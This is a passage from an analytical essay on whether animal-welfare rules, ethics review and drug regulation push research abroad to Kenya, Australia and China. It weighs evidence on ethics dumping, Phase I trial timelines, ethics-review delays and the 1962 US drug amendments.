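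Chatfield and Morton decline to judge the standard of care without all the facts. But using wild-caught animals clearly broke with British practice, since none of the 2,466 primates used in Britain in 2014 came from the wild. The case is good evidence of ethics dumping but weaker evidence that British law drove the work to Kenya, because baboons were also cheap and plentiful there.

Their remedy is for scientists from rich countries to apply their home country's standards wherever they work. Europeans would follow the EU directive in full and let outsiders audit the results. A foreign laboratory could still attract them with lower labour costs or faster review, but not with savings from lower animal welfare standards.

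Chatfield and Morton don't think a second ethics review by the Western university would solve the problem, because most such universities know little about other countries' rules. This objection seems too strong, since a committee in Britain can ask where the baboons came from without knowing Kenyan law. But the committee can't see what happens in the operating room, so somebody still has to inspect the laboratory. Kenya had few people to do that. In a survey published in 2011, 28 of 39 leading institutions had no committee to review animal experiments.

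### Who could enforce equal standards

Research funders have the most direct power, because they can refuse to pay. The EU required partners in projects under its Horizon 2020 research programme to comply with EU law. The NIH's rules for work abroad are looser, and neither funder has this power over a company that spends its own money.

Funding bans can also fail to target careless laboratories. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Defund China's labs and save America's pets* praised a farm bill provision that would stop the USDA from funding animal experiments in China, Russia and several other countries. Because the ban applies by country, it would cut off a careful laboratory in Beijing but still allow funding for a careless one in a country not on the list.

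Journals could refuse papers from laboratories with lower standards, but they see the work only after the animals have suffered, and companies don't have to publish at all. Editors would also have to rely on paperwork. *Journals can help protect animal welfare* (2026), a letter to *Science*, defended a primate study partly by citing its approval by a committee at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Editors can confirm that a committee approved a study, but they can't easily tell how carefully it reviewed the work.

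Drug regulators could demand proof that animals were treated well before accepting data from them. EU cosmetics law offers a precedent. Since 2013 it has barred companies from selling products that were tested on animals or contain ingredients tested that way, so a company can't escape the rule by testing elsewhere. In *Exporting moral problems in animal research*, a veterinary thesis from Vienna, Marin (2024) looks for similar tools in other industries and thinks the most promising is supply-chain control, which companies already use to trace raw materials. For a drug, this would mean recording where each monkey came from and what happened to it. Marin lists likely weaknesses, including hidden information, conflicts with free trade and the difficulty of checking compliance.

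Medicines pose a further problem, because refusing a drug for Alzheimer's would hurt patients, whereas a country can do without a new lipstick. If the regulator told the company to repeat its tests in a better laboratory, more monkeys would suffer. So the rule would have to be in force before the tests began, and even then it would miss the early research that never appears in an application.

Marin also wants a global certificate for laboratories. AAALAC International already accredits them in many countries, but accreditation doesn't guarantee compliance. The American Anti-Vivisection Society points to an analysis in which 42% of inspected American facilities were accredited, compared with 73% of those cited for the more serious violations. These figures don't show that accreditation makes matters worse, because larger laboratories may be more likely both to seek accreditation and to have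 violations.

Countries also disagree about what the standard should be. *Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* (Davies, 2021) contrasts Britain, where the state licenses animal research, with America, where local committees oversee it and many laboratory rodents have no legal protection. If British and American teams each followed their home rules in the same Nairobi laboratory, mice in neighbouring cages could have different protections.

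### Refusing to take part

The consequentialist test used so far is whether a law has good results, mainly whether it reduces animal suffering. Some people would judge the law differently. A vet who thinks an experiment is cruel may refuse to perform it, even knowing that a colleague will do it instead. A country could refuse to host or fund an experiment it considers wrong, whatever other countries do. If the research then moved abroad, that wouldn't show that the law had failed, because reducing total animal suffering worldwide was never its only purpose.

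PETA's motto includes the words "animals are not ours to experiment on", which fits this view. The Economist attributes a similarly compatible argument to campaigners, that experiments are wrong because animals can't consent. A macaque can't consent in either Amsterdam or Shanghai. People who think experiments are wrong for these reasons can oppose them at home even if PETA is wrong about outsourcing.

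But a country that refuses to take part must decide what counts as taking part. Funding experiments in Nairobi or hiring a laboratory in Beijing surely counts. Buying the finished drug is harder to judge. It can't hurt the monkeys that have already died, but expected sales help fund the next experiments, so the charge of hypocrisy has some force. The country could avoid that charge by refusing the drug, but then its patients would go without the treatment.

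This view also doesn't excuse every rule that drives research away. An authority that rejects a project after a harm-benefit analysis has judged the experiment wrong, so it has a reason to keep out of it. But if a scientist leaves because permission for an acceptable experiment took a year, the government can't defend the delay as a matter of conscience, because nobody has judged the experiment wrong.

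## Why are first human trials moving to Australia and China?

Companies can move human trials abroad as well as animal experiments. In 2021, China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase I trials, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan by the US Department of Health and Human Services. In 2024, China also overtook the United States in registered trials of all kinds, with over 7,100, or 39% of the world's total.

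Australia runs far fewer trials, but the number has grown fast. Willson, Seidler and colleagues (2022), in *Latest update of the clinical trials landscape in Australia (2006-2020)*, counted 35 Phase I drug trials registered in 2006 and 222 in 2020, including trials that combined Phases I and II. North American biotechnology companies now sponsor 42% of Australia's Phase I cancer trials, according to *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants faster scientific and industrial progress.

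National totals of first human trials are weak evidence that trials have moved abroad, because much of China's growth comes from its own industry. USC Schaeffer Center's *Comments on Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) reports that 46% of the new drug molecules entering first human trials in the first half of 2025 came from Chinese companies. Australian trials with American sponsors are better evidence, since many of those companies could have run them in the United States.

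### From candidate drug to first dose

IFP estimated that a company takes about 26.5 months in the United States and 19 in Australia to go from choosing a candidate drug to giving the first person a dose.

| Step | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Making the drug | Companies often apply near-commercial standards | Phase I is exempt from the full standards |
| Animal studies | Safety data, and often evidence that the drug works | Safety data, and data on where the drug goes in the body |
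| Application | A file of hundreds or thousands of pages for the FDA | A short online notice to the regulator, with the main documents going to an ethics committee |
| Review | The FDA first, then usually the ethics board | One committee reviews science and ethics together |
| Hospital contracts | Each hospital negotiates its own | All hospitals use a common agreement |
| Total time | About 26.5 months | About 19 months |

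Manufacturing accounts for most of the gap. American law applies Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP), the quality standards for making medicines, to every drug. The FDA has said that its detailed CGMP regulations don't cover Phase I, but its guidance is vague about what companies may leave out. To be safe, many fully validate their laboratory tests, which means proving by experiment that each one is specific, sensitive, accurate and precise. For a new biological drug, developing and validating a single potency test can take six months to a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

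Companies also told IFP that FDA reviewers typically want several months of data showing that the drug stays stable in storage. Such data make sense for a medicine that pharmacies will keep for years, but a Phase I trial may use up its whole supply much sooner. Australia accepts data covering only the dosing period if the company keeps monitoring the drug's stability during the trial. IFP thinks Australia's lighter manufacturing requirements save six to nine months.

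Both countries expect animal safety data. American companies often add animal evidence that the drug works, although the FDA doesn't formally require it. IFP also cites a Reagan-Udall Foundation report of companies running long toxicity studies in two species only because an earlier drug of the same class had undergone them.

After the FDA lets a trial proceed, an American company still needs approval from an ethics board and a contract with each hospital. The boards usually don't begin until the FDA has finished, and hospital lawyers argue over payment and liability. IFP estimates that these two steps add about six months. Australian ethics committees start earlier and can meet with a company every week to settle problems.

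All these numbers are rough because little public information exists, and IFP relied heavily on interviews with biotechnology executives and investors, who would benefit from lighter rules. IFP's figures also don't fit together exactly. Its report elsewhere gives the American total as 18 to 24 months, and the separate savings add up to more than seven and a half months unless some of the work overlaps. A promotional page by MassBio, a Massachusetts biotechnology trade group, claims a saving of only two to six months. Australia is probably faster by several months, but nobody has measured the difference precisely.

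### Which rules cause the delay?

The FDA's review explains little of the move abroad, since it normally takes only 30 days. Australia's formal review may be slower, because its ethics committees typically take 8 to 12 weeks, according to *The Regulatory Environment for Cell Therapies in Australia*. Australia saves time by requiring less before the review and letting other preparations continue during it.

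The FDA also stops fairly few trials. In the 2013 fiscal year it put 125 of 1,410 new applications (8.9%) on hold, mostly over manufacturing, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026). But the fear of a hold can slow companies that never receive one. A small company with little cash may choose to spend six months collecting stability data rather than face a one-in-eleven chance of a hold.

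HHS largely accepts this explanation. In its plan, it admits that the FDA has not clearly communicated what a first human trial requires, which leaves companies to guess. Some submit more than six months of stability data, though under FDA guidance they need only enough to cover the trial. The admission carries some weight because HHS is criticising its own agency.

HHS also reports that companies take an average of 380 days to go from requesting an early meeting with the FDA to submitting their application. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, gives 220 days for China. Both figures include time companies need to make and test their drugs, so they don't measure regulatory delay alone.

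The evidence weakens the case for blaming animal-welfare or ethics rules. The largest delay comes from manufacturing standards, which exist to protect patients from contaminated or unstable drugs and don't involve animal ethics committees. The extra animal studies come from drug regulators' expectations and companies' habits, and a company still needs animal safety data to start in Australia.

Ethics review also matters more in Australia than in the United States, because Australian ethics committees do scientific work that the FDA does in the United States. American ethics boards do add delay, but partly because they wait for earlier steps to finish. The evidence therefore supports complaints about vague drug rules and cautious companies much better than complaints about ethics review or animal protection.

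The implant company from the earlier example could also use Australia's notification scheme, which covers devices. The implant maker Synchron ran an early trial there. But the company couldn't assume that it would save the six to nine months IFP estimates for drugs, because electrodes don't need a potency test.

### What a delay costs

According to IFP, a typical biotechnology company spends about $2 million a month. At that rate, a wait of six to nine months would cost $12 million to $18 million. A Phase I trial costs $1.2 million to $2.5 million in Australia and $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the United States, so even a six-month wait would cost nearly twice as much as the most expensive trial.

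This calculation overstates what the company saves by going to Australia. The $2 million covers everything the company does, including research on other drugs that would continue anyway. Some of the money buys manufacturing work that the company will need later if the drug succeeds. If it holds its next trial in the United States, it will have to file an application with the FDA then, so going to Australia only postpones that part of the work.

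If half of the company's spending goes to this drug, and a third of that half buys work the company would need later anyway, a delay of six to nine months wastes $4 million to $6 million. These fractions are invented, but the result is still well above the cost of an Australian trial.

Even postponing work has value. About 90% of new medicines fail between the laboratory and the market, and a company whose drug fails in Phase I never has to perfect its manufacturing process.

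Delay can also put a small company out of business. Biotechnology companies typically have enough cash for about two years, so a wait of seven and a half months uses nearly a third of it. Investors often want results from human trials before they provide more money. IFP cites an average rise of 87% in a company's value when it moves from laboratory research to human trials, though companies that reach trials probably had better drugs to begin with.

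### Australia's tax credit

Australia also offers a refundable tax credit for research. A company without revenue can get back 43.5% of its eligible research spending, including the cost of a Phase I trial. The government pays the credit in cash even if the company owes no tax.

IFP estimates that Australian trials cost about 28% less than American ones before tax incentives, so a trial that costs $3 million in the United States would cost $2.16 million in Australia. If all of that spending qualifies for Australia's tax credit, the government returns $0.94 million and the company pays $1.22 million. Slightly more than half of the $1.78 million saving therefore comes from the tax credit, which is unrelated to how strictly either country regulates trials.

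Whether the credit changes a company's decision depends on how much money the company would waste while waiting. If it would waste $4 million to $6 million, the $0.94 million credit is a bonus, which is how the headline of Clinical Research News' *Tax Rebates ‘Icing on the Cake’ for Biotechs Doing Phase 1 Trials* (2024) describes such rebates. If the company could use the waiting time productively, the credit might matter more than the speed.

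Australia's trial counts don't show why companies run their first human trials there. The notification scheme was in force the whole time that registered Phase I trials grew sixfold, so its existence alone can't explain the growth. The tax credit, rising American demands, new biotechnology companies and better registration may all have contributed. A better test would be whether companies too big to qualify for the cash refund also go to Australia for their first trials. If they do, they are probably going for speed.

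### Is the Australian route riskier?

IFP says Australia is no less safe, citing more than 18,000 Australian trials since 2006 "with no evidence of differences in safety outcomes". That number appears to come from the registry that Willson and colleagues analysed, which contained 18,453 trials from 2006 to 2020. These trials included tests of surgery, exercise, special diets and counselling. Only 1,796, fewer than one in ten, were Phase I drug trials.

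Willson and colleagues counted the trials and described their design. They didn't compare injuries in Australia and the United States, and IFP gives no injury rate for either country, so "no evidence of differences" is much weaker than evidence of no difference.

The participants and drugs may also differ between the two countries. Companies might send gentler drugs to Australia, or drugs for which an American reviewer would demand a lot of expensive data. Australia also has a second, stricter scheme for some riskier or more novel treatments. Researchers would need to account for which scheme each trial used, match similar drugs, doses and participants, and check that hospitals in both countries reported injuries equally well.

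Australia has probably tested enough people for such a study. If its 1,796 Phase I trials enrolled an average of 30 people, a figure assumed for illustration, they included about 54,000 participants, far more than the earlier estimate of about 3,000 for each route. Someone would have to collect the injury reports from companies, hospitals and ethics committees and publish them in a comparable form.

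In 2013 the FDA put about one in eleven applications on hold. Under its notification scheme, Australia relies on ethics committees to notice the kinds of fault that led to those holds. If the committees missed them, some Australian participants would receive drugs that the FDA would have stopped. But the committees may notice those faults too, and some holds may concern missing information rather than a dangerous drug. The Australian trials are good evidence that companies move to a faster route, but they don't show whether that route is more dangerous.

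### China's faster system

China's advantage comes more from government policy, which has made biotechnology a national priority. The government reduced a backlog of drug applications after reforms in 2015 and increased public investment in biomedicine after further reforms in September 2025. It also requires companies to commit to starting a trial within 12 weeks of applying. HHS reports that Chinese companies get from an early discovery to a trial application 50% to 70% faster than companies elsewhere.

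Trials also run faster in China. According to an analysis by the consultancy Deallus, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a Phase I trial takes an average of seven months in China and 17 in the United States. Quicker permission can't explain this gap, because it arises after a trial has begun. Recruitment probably explains part of it, because large Chinese hospitals treat so many patients. HHS calls finding and keeping participants a major challenge for American hospitals, whose doctors have little spare time and may not know which patients qualify.

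Fewer animal tests probably don't explain the move to China, because Chinese developers buy many monkeys. An American company that moved its trial there would probably still have to pay for monkeys.

China also allows investigator-initiated trials, which a doctor or scientist leads instead of a drug company. For some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, a researcher with funding can begin testing on patients while a comparable American trial might wait years. HHS acknowledges that this flexibility involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". Of the routes described here, this one comes closest to what critics of regulation fear, since patients may receive a very new treatment with less outside scrutiny. But a dying patient may reasonably accept more risk to get that treatment, and HHS's warning doesn't show how often these trials injure people.

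The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) held a meeting on the subject on 23 January 2026. It invited people from universities, federal agencies, congressional offices, biotechnology companies, contract research firms and investors. DCRI's *Phase 1 Trials* (2026), a summary of the discussion, warns that consent standards vary abroad and that patients may have less say in their treatment where the government directs health care. DCRI's *As Early-Phase Trials Move Overseas, Experts Urge the U.S. to Act* (2026) adds that where American oversight is limited, it is hard to check whether foreign hospitals follow good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials.

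Poor data from Chinese trials could endanger people in other countries. If a trial failed to record liver damage at a high dose, doctors in Boston might give the same dose to participants in the next trial. The Duke group recommended inspections, records for individual patients and stricter proof of consent. These are sensible precautions, but its summary gives no injury rates or examples of false data. Many of the group's participants also wanted to help the United States compete with China. The summary is much more favorable to Australia, praising its "remarkable safety record" without giving figures.

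American policy has also begun to discourage trials in China. In June 2025 the FDA halted new trials that would send certain genetic samples there, according to *HHS Proposes Clinical Trial Reform To Catch Chinese Biotech Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a national security think tank. FDD cites industry data showing that nearly 80% of American biotechnology companies work with at least one Chinese contract developer or manufacturer. These ties make it easier for companies to hold trials in China and harder to move their trials elsewhere.

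### Operation TrialBlazer

HHS announced its response, Operation TrialBlazer, on 22 June 2026. The FDA plans to specify which manufacturing data a Phase I trial needs and which can wait. It also plans to drop animal toxicity studies that add little, such as when doctors already have enough human data on a drug or know its class well. Developing one antibody drug can use hundreds of animals.

The plan's main experiment is the Expedited IND pilot. A company works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or contract research firm, which advises on the drug's manufacture, the animal data and the trial plan. The FDA still decides whether the trial can begin, but it reviews each part of the application as it arrives instead of waiting for the complete file. The 30-day review period starts when the last part arrives, and the agency may clear the trial sooner.

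The FDA launched the pilot on 15 September and accepted applications until 30 October (FDA, 2026). In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said there was strong interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the FDA would choose the outside reviewers by the end of the year and that companies would begin submitting applications in 2027. So it's too early to know whether the pilot saves time.

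The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit group that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the pilot as first proposed. It argued that the FDA had not shown its 30-day review to be a major barrier. That is true, but much of the pilot concerns the months before the review. The group's more serious objection is that companies will pay the institutions that advise them. An institution that wants repeat business may play down a warning sign in the animal data or endorse too high a dose. It might also run both the trial and the ethics board that reviews it. These conflicts of interest could make trials more dangerous, even if the pilot succeeds in bringing them back to the United States.

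MRCT Center (2026), a Harvard-affiliated centre that works on international trials, supports the pilot but wants protection against these conflicts. It recommends that people who advise a company not vote on its ethics application, and that nobody's fee depend on approval. Like IFP, the centre also fears that the institutions will become an extra layer of review. It therefore wants the FDA to measure the whole period from a company's first contact with an institution to the first dose. If only the FDA's part were measured, a trial that the FDA cleared two weeks early would count as a success even if the institution had taken four months.

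Contract research firms have the same worry and a commercial interest in the outcome. ACRO (2026), their trade association, warned of "a new layer of complexity and bureaucracy", but also argued that only contract research firms were already able to support commercial applications. MassBio (2026) recommended Massachusetts hospitals and universities for the role, but it has also promoted Australia as a way to avoid American paperwork. *Why Australia for your clinical development strategy*, from the contract research firm IQVIA, advertises Australian trials as significantly cheaper than American ones. These organisations know the process well, but they can earn money from trials in either country. IFP, which wants the pilot to go further, and the National Center for Health Research, which opposed it, both doubt that the 30-day review is the main problem, and their agreement is more persuasive.

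Richard Graham, a co-founder of TruTechnologies, told Clinical Trials Arena that even a faster American application would have to compete with Australia, which requires no such application and offers the tax credit. IFP wants Congress to narrow the gap by exempting early trials from the CGMP law and letting the FDA rely on the institutions' judgement. If the United States matched Australia's speed, companies' choices would show how much the rules had mattered, because those that still went to Australia would probably be going for the money.

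## Do ethics review and product approval slow medicine, and what safety do they buy?

A new treatment needs an ethics committee's approval before each human trial and a regulator's approval before it goes on sale. Critics say that patients die because both approvals delay good treatments. The argument about riskier testing depends mostly on the rules for starting trials, but researchers have measured the effects of product approval far better than the effects of those rules.

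### How long ethics review takes

Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reports that applications in the Australian state of New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in ethics review in 2012 (range 33 to 165). Committees had the applications for 45 of those days, and researchers had them back for the other 32, presumably to make changes. The 77 days are about a tenth of the 26.5 months that an American company takes to get from choosing a drug to giving the first dose.

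Reviews can be quicker. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, a survey of hospitals in lower- and middle-income countries, found that a typical study took about 35 days to approve. More than half the committees met only once every month or two, so an application that just missed a meeting could wait weeks for the next one.

Studies that involve many hospitals take much longer to approve. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracks the approval of a traumatic brain injury study at 66 centres in 18 countries. The study was observational, so it tested no new treatment, but the median centre still waited 114 days for all its approvals, and a quarter waited more than 224 days. More than half the countries required a further approval after the main one, which could extend the wait to 535 days.

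The cost in money is harder to find. Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues (2026), in *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies*, used ChatGPT and Gemini to estimate the hours spent on ethics approval for a German study of existing patient records. The estimates, 4 to 10 hours for researchers to submit the study and another 4.5 to 8.5 hours for the committee to process it, are therefore little better than guesses. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* recommends that researchers start recording their staff's hours, because one or two case studies are not enough to work out a national cost.

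Silberman and Kahn reviewed the American evidence in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* and concluded that ethics review does burden research, but that nobody can say how much. They thought the evidence of a burden was good enough to act on only for studies that several local committees review separately.

### When many committees judge one study

Committees in each country reviewed the same plan for the European brain-injury study. Eight countries approved it after one round of review, six after two and four after three. Some of that variation comes from national law, but some probably comes from the committees themselves.

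Different decisions by ethics committees about the same study show that the committees are inconsistent, but not which of them is right. Researchers tend to treat such differences as proof that the stricter committee was unreasonable. Hunter describes a study in five Western countries whose organisers complained that an overzealous committee had hampered the work in New Zealand. He points out that one could equally say that only the New Zealand committee had noticed the risks.

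The American remedy was to have one committee review a study for every hospital taking part. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* explains that separate reviews repeated each other's work, contradicted each other and used up large parts of grants. Some research suggested that repeated review also made studies less likely to meet ethical standards. In 2018 the government revised the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, to require a single committee for federally funded studies at several American sites.

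It's not clear that using a shared committee has saved time. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial of a children's device in which the shared committee took 11 months to approve the first hospital and then about one month for each later one. American hospitals in a comparison group took about two months on average to approve industry-linked studies. If ten hospitals had each used their own committee at the same time, and each had taken two months, they could all have started after two months, compared with about a year under the shared committee. The same paper cites an earlier analysis in which shared committees decided on company-sponsored trials in a fifth of the time that local ones took, so the 11 months may mostly reflect the difficulty of setting up a new arrangement.

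*Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, which draws on the experience of a national trial network, supports that reading. Research teams found the system confusing at first but got better at using it with experience. The paper also warns against judging the reform by speed alone and says planners paid too little attention to the costs of single review.

The argument resumed in 2026, when Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Western University in Canada, wrote that ethics review was killing patients. Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that committees delay trials, and that single review had ended any earlier delays. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) answered that studies since 2018 had found persistent delays and, in some cases, more work than before. He added that the single-review rule doesn't cover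 most trials run by companies. That matters here because companies mostly fund their own tests of new drugs and implants.

Pearce has the stronger argument in this exchange. His best evidence is the Real-Time IRB project, which cut a committee's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. More than two thirds of the original wait was therefore avoidable, at least in that project. His other figures are weaker evidence. In one large American study, a median of 216 days passed between the first planning call and the central committee's approval, but the researchers presumably spent part of that time preparing the application.

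### Counting the deaths from delay

The simplest way to estimate how many deaths a delay causes is to multiply the number of lives that progress saves each year by the length of the delay in years. Australian researchers did this for cancer. About 36,000 Australians died of it each year, and survival was improving by roughly 1% annually, or 360 lives. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months, a sixth of a year, so they estimated that the delay led to 60 deaths. This assumes that all improvement in Australian cancer survival comes from research that waits for Australian committees, although much of it must come from better care or from trials abroad.

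In 2011 the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider published a more careful method. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase for heart attacks. Until its results appeared in 1988, cardiologists decided for themselves whether to use these drugs (Undark, 2024). The trial showed that the two together cut deaths from heart attacks and related causes by 42% over five weeks.

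The ISIS-2 trial recruited about 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries. Britain supplied 6,000 of them and the United States only 400. In Britain, a doctor could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research. An American patient had to sign a 1,750-word form in the middle of a heart attack. The trial's leaders blamed the form for the poor American recruitment. Whitney and Schneider calculated that if the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain did, the trial would have finished eight months sooner.

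Their formula for the lives lost is:

eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in the treatment's use

American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart-attack patients in 1987. About 31% of them, or 19,633 a month, could have had the treatment, which saved 5.6 of every 100 patients. Hardly any American cardiologists used it before the trial, and about three quarters of eligible patients got it ten years later, a rise of 75 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives about 6,600 deaths. The published total is 6,538, and rounding probably explains the difference.

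The answer depends heavily on the length of the delay.

| What changes in the calculation | American deaths |
|---|---|
| Nothing: eight months' delay, 5.6 lives saved per 100 patients | 6,600 |
| The trial leaders' own estimate of the delay, six months | 4,900 |
| Recruitment in proportion to population, a delay of 20 months | 16,500 |
| Lowest plausible benefit, 4.5 lives per 100 | 5,300 |
| Highest plausible benefit, 6.6 lives per 100 | 7,800 |
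| A 77-day committee review in place of the recruitment delay | 2,100 |

Whitney and Schneider were open about most of the weaknesses. They couldn't prove how much of the recruitment shortfall was due to the consent form. They also chose a trial with an unusually large benefit for an unusually common disease, and they wrote that delays rarely cause thousands of deaths. Hunter complains that other critics of ethics review have used the number to make far more sweeping claims.

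Hunter's first objection is that the eight months came from the duty to get patients' informed consent, not from waiting for a committee. He thinks researchers would owe patients that duty even if no committee existed. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that they owed each patient 1,750 words. In an emergency, researchers can explain a trial honestly in much less time than that takes.

His second objection is that most trials don't find a life-saving treatment, and that delaying a trial with a negative result causes no deaths. The claim about negative results is too strong, because some trials test treatments that doctors already use, and a trial that shows such a treatment is useless or harmful saves patients from it.

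Hunter puts most weight on a third objection, that researchers who are waiting for approval work on something else, so the total amount of research and the number of lives it saves should stay about the same. Hunter has shown that researchers' time isn't wasted, but a delay can still hurt patients without reducing the amount of research. Suppose a hospital finishes one useful trial every January. A new review step adds three months, and the staff fill the time with other projects, so the hospital still finishes one trial a year, but now in April. Each year's patients wait three months longer for the new treatment.

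So ethics delay probably does some harm, but far less than the ISIS-2 figure suggests. It would do no harm in most trials and a great deal in a few.

### Consent in an emergency

All these deaths happen to patients outside the trial, who get a treatment later than they could have. Another trial provides evidence that a protective rule can also make testing more dangerous for the people who take part.

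CRASH-2 tested a drug for severe bleeding after an injury, where every hour matters. *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, summarises a letter in which researchers argued that about one sixth of the trial's patients missed the chance to benefit because what they called "consent rituals" delayed their treatment. The researchers also argued that asking for consent is unethical when the delay could make the treatment less effective.

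The delay harmed the participants, whom the rule existed to protect, but this became clear only because the drug worked. If the drug had been dangerous, the same delay would have spared some patients, and nobody knew in advance whether it would help or harm. The case is a good argument for a faster consent procedure in emergencies, but it has little bearing on a planned operation such as a brain implant, where the surgeon and the patient have weeks to talk.

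Like research that moves abroad, ISIS-2 got its patients from countries that required less of doctors, so the strict American rule didn't stop it. British patients took the same drugs and ran the same physical risks as American patients would have, but they knew less about the trial.

### What ethics review prevents

The best evidence that ethics review is beneficial is indirect. Researchers have read committees' letters asking for changes and inferred what harms the changes would prevent. According to Hunter, most of these harms were fairly minor, and the changes were beneficial only if the committee's judgement was correct.

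Injuries that review prevents are hard to count because they leave little evidence. If a committee asks a company to halve the starting dose and nobody falls ill, we can't tell how many people, if any, the higher dose would have hurt. There is even less evidence about dangerous studies that researchers never propose because a committee would obviously refuse them. Ethics committees would also not approve the ideal test, which would assign some studies to review and let others go ahead without it.

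The United States keeps poor records of research injuries. Hunter quotes a 2004 complaint that nobody could say how many studies were under way, how many people had enrolled or how many had died because of the research. Without those numbers, nobody can check whether injuries became rarer when review became stricter.

Ethics committees also miss risks. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University that a committee had approved. The FDA had not approved the drug for that use, and the experiment offered her no medical benefit. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch told Undark that ethics review is "not a promise" that nothing bad will happen to a participant, and means only that a group of reasonable people found the study acceptable to offer.

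A review of Whitney's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that the stricter American system in force since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. These two estimates are not equally reliable, because the deaths from delay are estimated with reasoning that works best for rare, very large successes like ISIS-2, while the deaths prevented aren't recorded anywhere. The comparison is also with the lighter review that came before, so even if the estimates are right, they support returning to lighter review rather than abolishing review.

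### The two mistakes a regulator can make

A regulator can approve a harmful or useless product (a Type I error), or it can delay or reject a good one (a Type II error). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, because a regulator that demands more proof will stop more bad products but also hold up more good ones.

Approving a harmful drug is a much more visible mistake than delaying a good one. A patient injured by a drug can be identified, and may hire a lawyer or appear in the newspapers. When a patient dies of a heart attack eight months before a treatment becomes available, the family doesn't know that a delay was involved, and usually the regulator doesn't either. Officials who want to keep their jobs therefore have good reason to be more afraid of approving a harmful drug. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) centres his case against ethics committees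 on this asymmetry, because their members don't risk their own lives by delaying a trial.

The second mistake is sometimes visible. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained mainly that it was slow, and organised patient groups helped get Congress to act. People who have a fatal disease and know of a promising drug can campaign for it, but people who will develop the disease in five years can't.

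How cautious a regulator should be depends on the disease. A standard drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Pearce cites an analysis that weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one for patients with pancreatic cancer, which kills most people who have it. It estimated that the best figure for them was between 23.9% and 27.8%, because dying patients lose relatively little from trying a drug that doesn't work. By the same logic, a healthy volunteer, who has nothing to gain from the drug, should want a regulator to be very cautious.

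Pearce also claims that regulators cause thousands of deaths by withholding good drugs from dying patients for each life they save by rejecting bad ones. Most of his evidence concerns the approval of finished products and has little to do with ethics committees. For example, he cites a finding that China had approved only about half of 242 rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, with a median lag of nearly three years. Those drugs had already been through their trials, and some of the delay may have come from companies that were slow to apply.

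By his own account, the decisive change in Covid-19 vaccine development was that the American government paid for trials, manufacturing and purchasing to go ahead at the same time. This combination of money and good organisation would have worked with the same ethics committees meeting more often, so the vaccines' speed does not prove that ethics rules needlessly slow research, as he claims it does.

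### The 1962 drug amendments

The classic study of product approval, by Sam Peltzman, examines a 1962 change in American drug law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, but after the thalidomide disaster Congress also required them to prove that it worked.

Peltzman compared the years before and after the law changed. An average of 42 drugs based on a new chemical reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had been rising slowly before the change and dropped immediately after it. New combinations and versions of existing drugs fell even further, from 298 a year to 94.

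In 1973 Peltzman reported that he could find no measurable improvement in the drugs that reached the market under the law, which was meant to get rid of useless ones. Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, but he concluded that consumers had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from the extra proof.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins responded in the same journal two years later with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). A 1977 essay, which the Cato Institute has put online, describes policy experts' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

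But the law may not have caused the whole fall in new drugs. Thalidomide also frightened doctors, patients and companies, who might have become more cautious without a new law. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same science and the same scare but not the American amendments. They found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but further in the United States. So Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, but he attributed too much of the fall to it.

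The 1962 law gave the FDA control over trials in people as well as over sales. Peltzman counted only drugs that reached the market, so we can't tell from his count whether companies gave up because early trials had become harder to start or because the final proof had become more expensive. He also didn't measure what happened to trial participants.

More recent evidence comes from smaller regulatory changes. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) studied a 2017 law that made it easier to sell generic drugs, cheap copies of existing drugs. More companies entered the market and prices fell, which discouraged some innovation, but he calculated that consumers gained more than they lost. He also found very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Neither result is strong evidence about first human trials, since the generic drugs were already familiar medicines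 and the vaccines were approved during an emergency.

### Faster approval for a fee

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their drugs, and the fees paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to review drugs that could offer a major advance within six months and most others within twelve (later ten).

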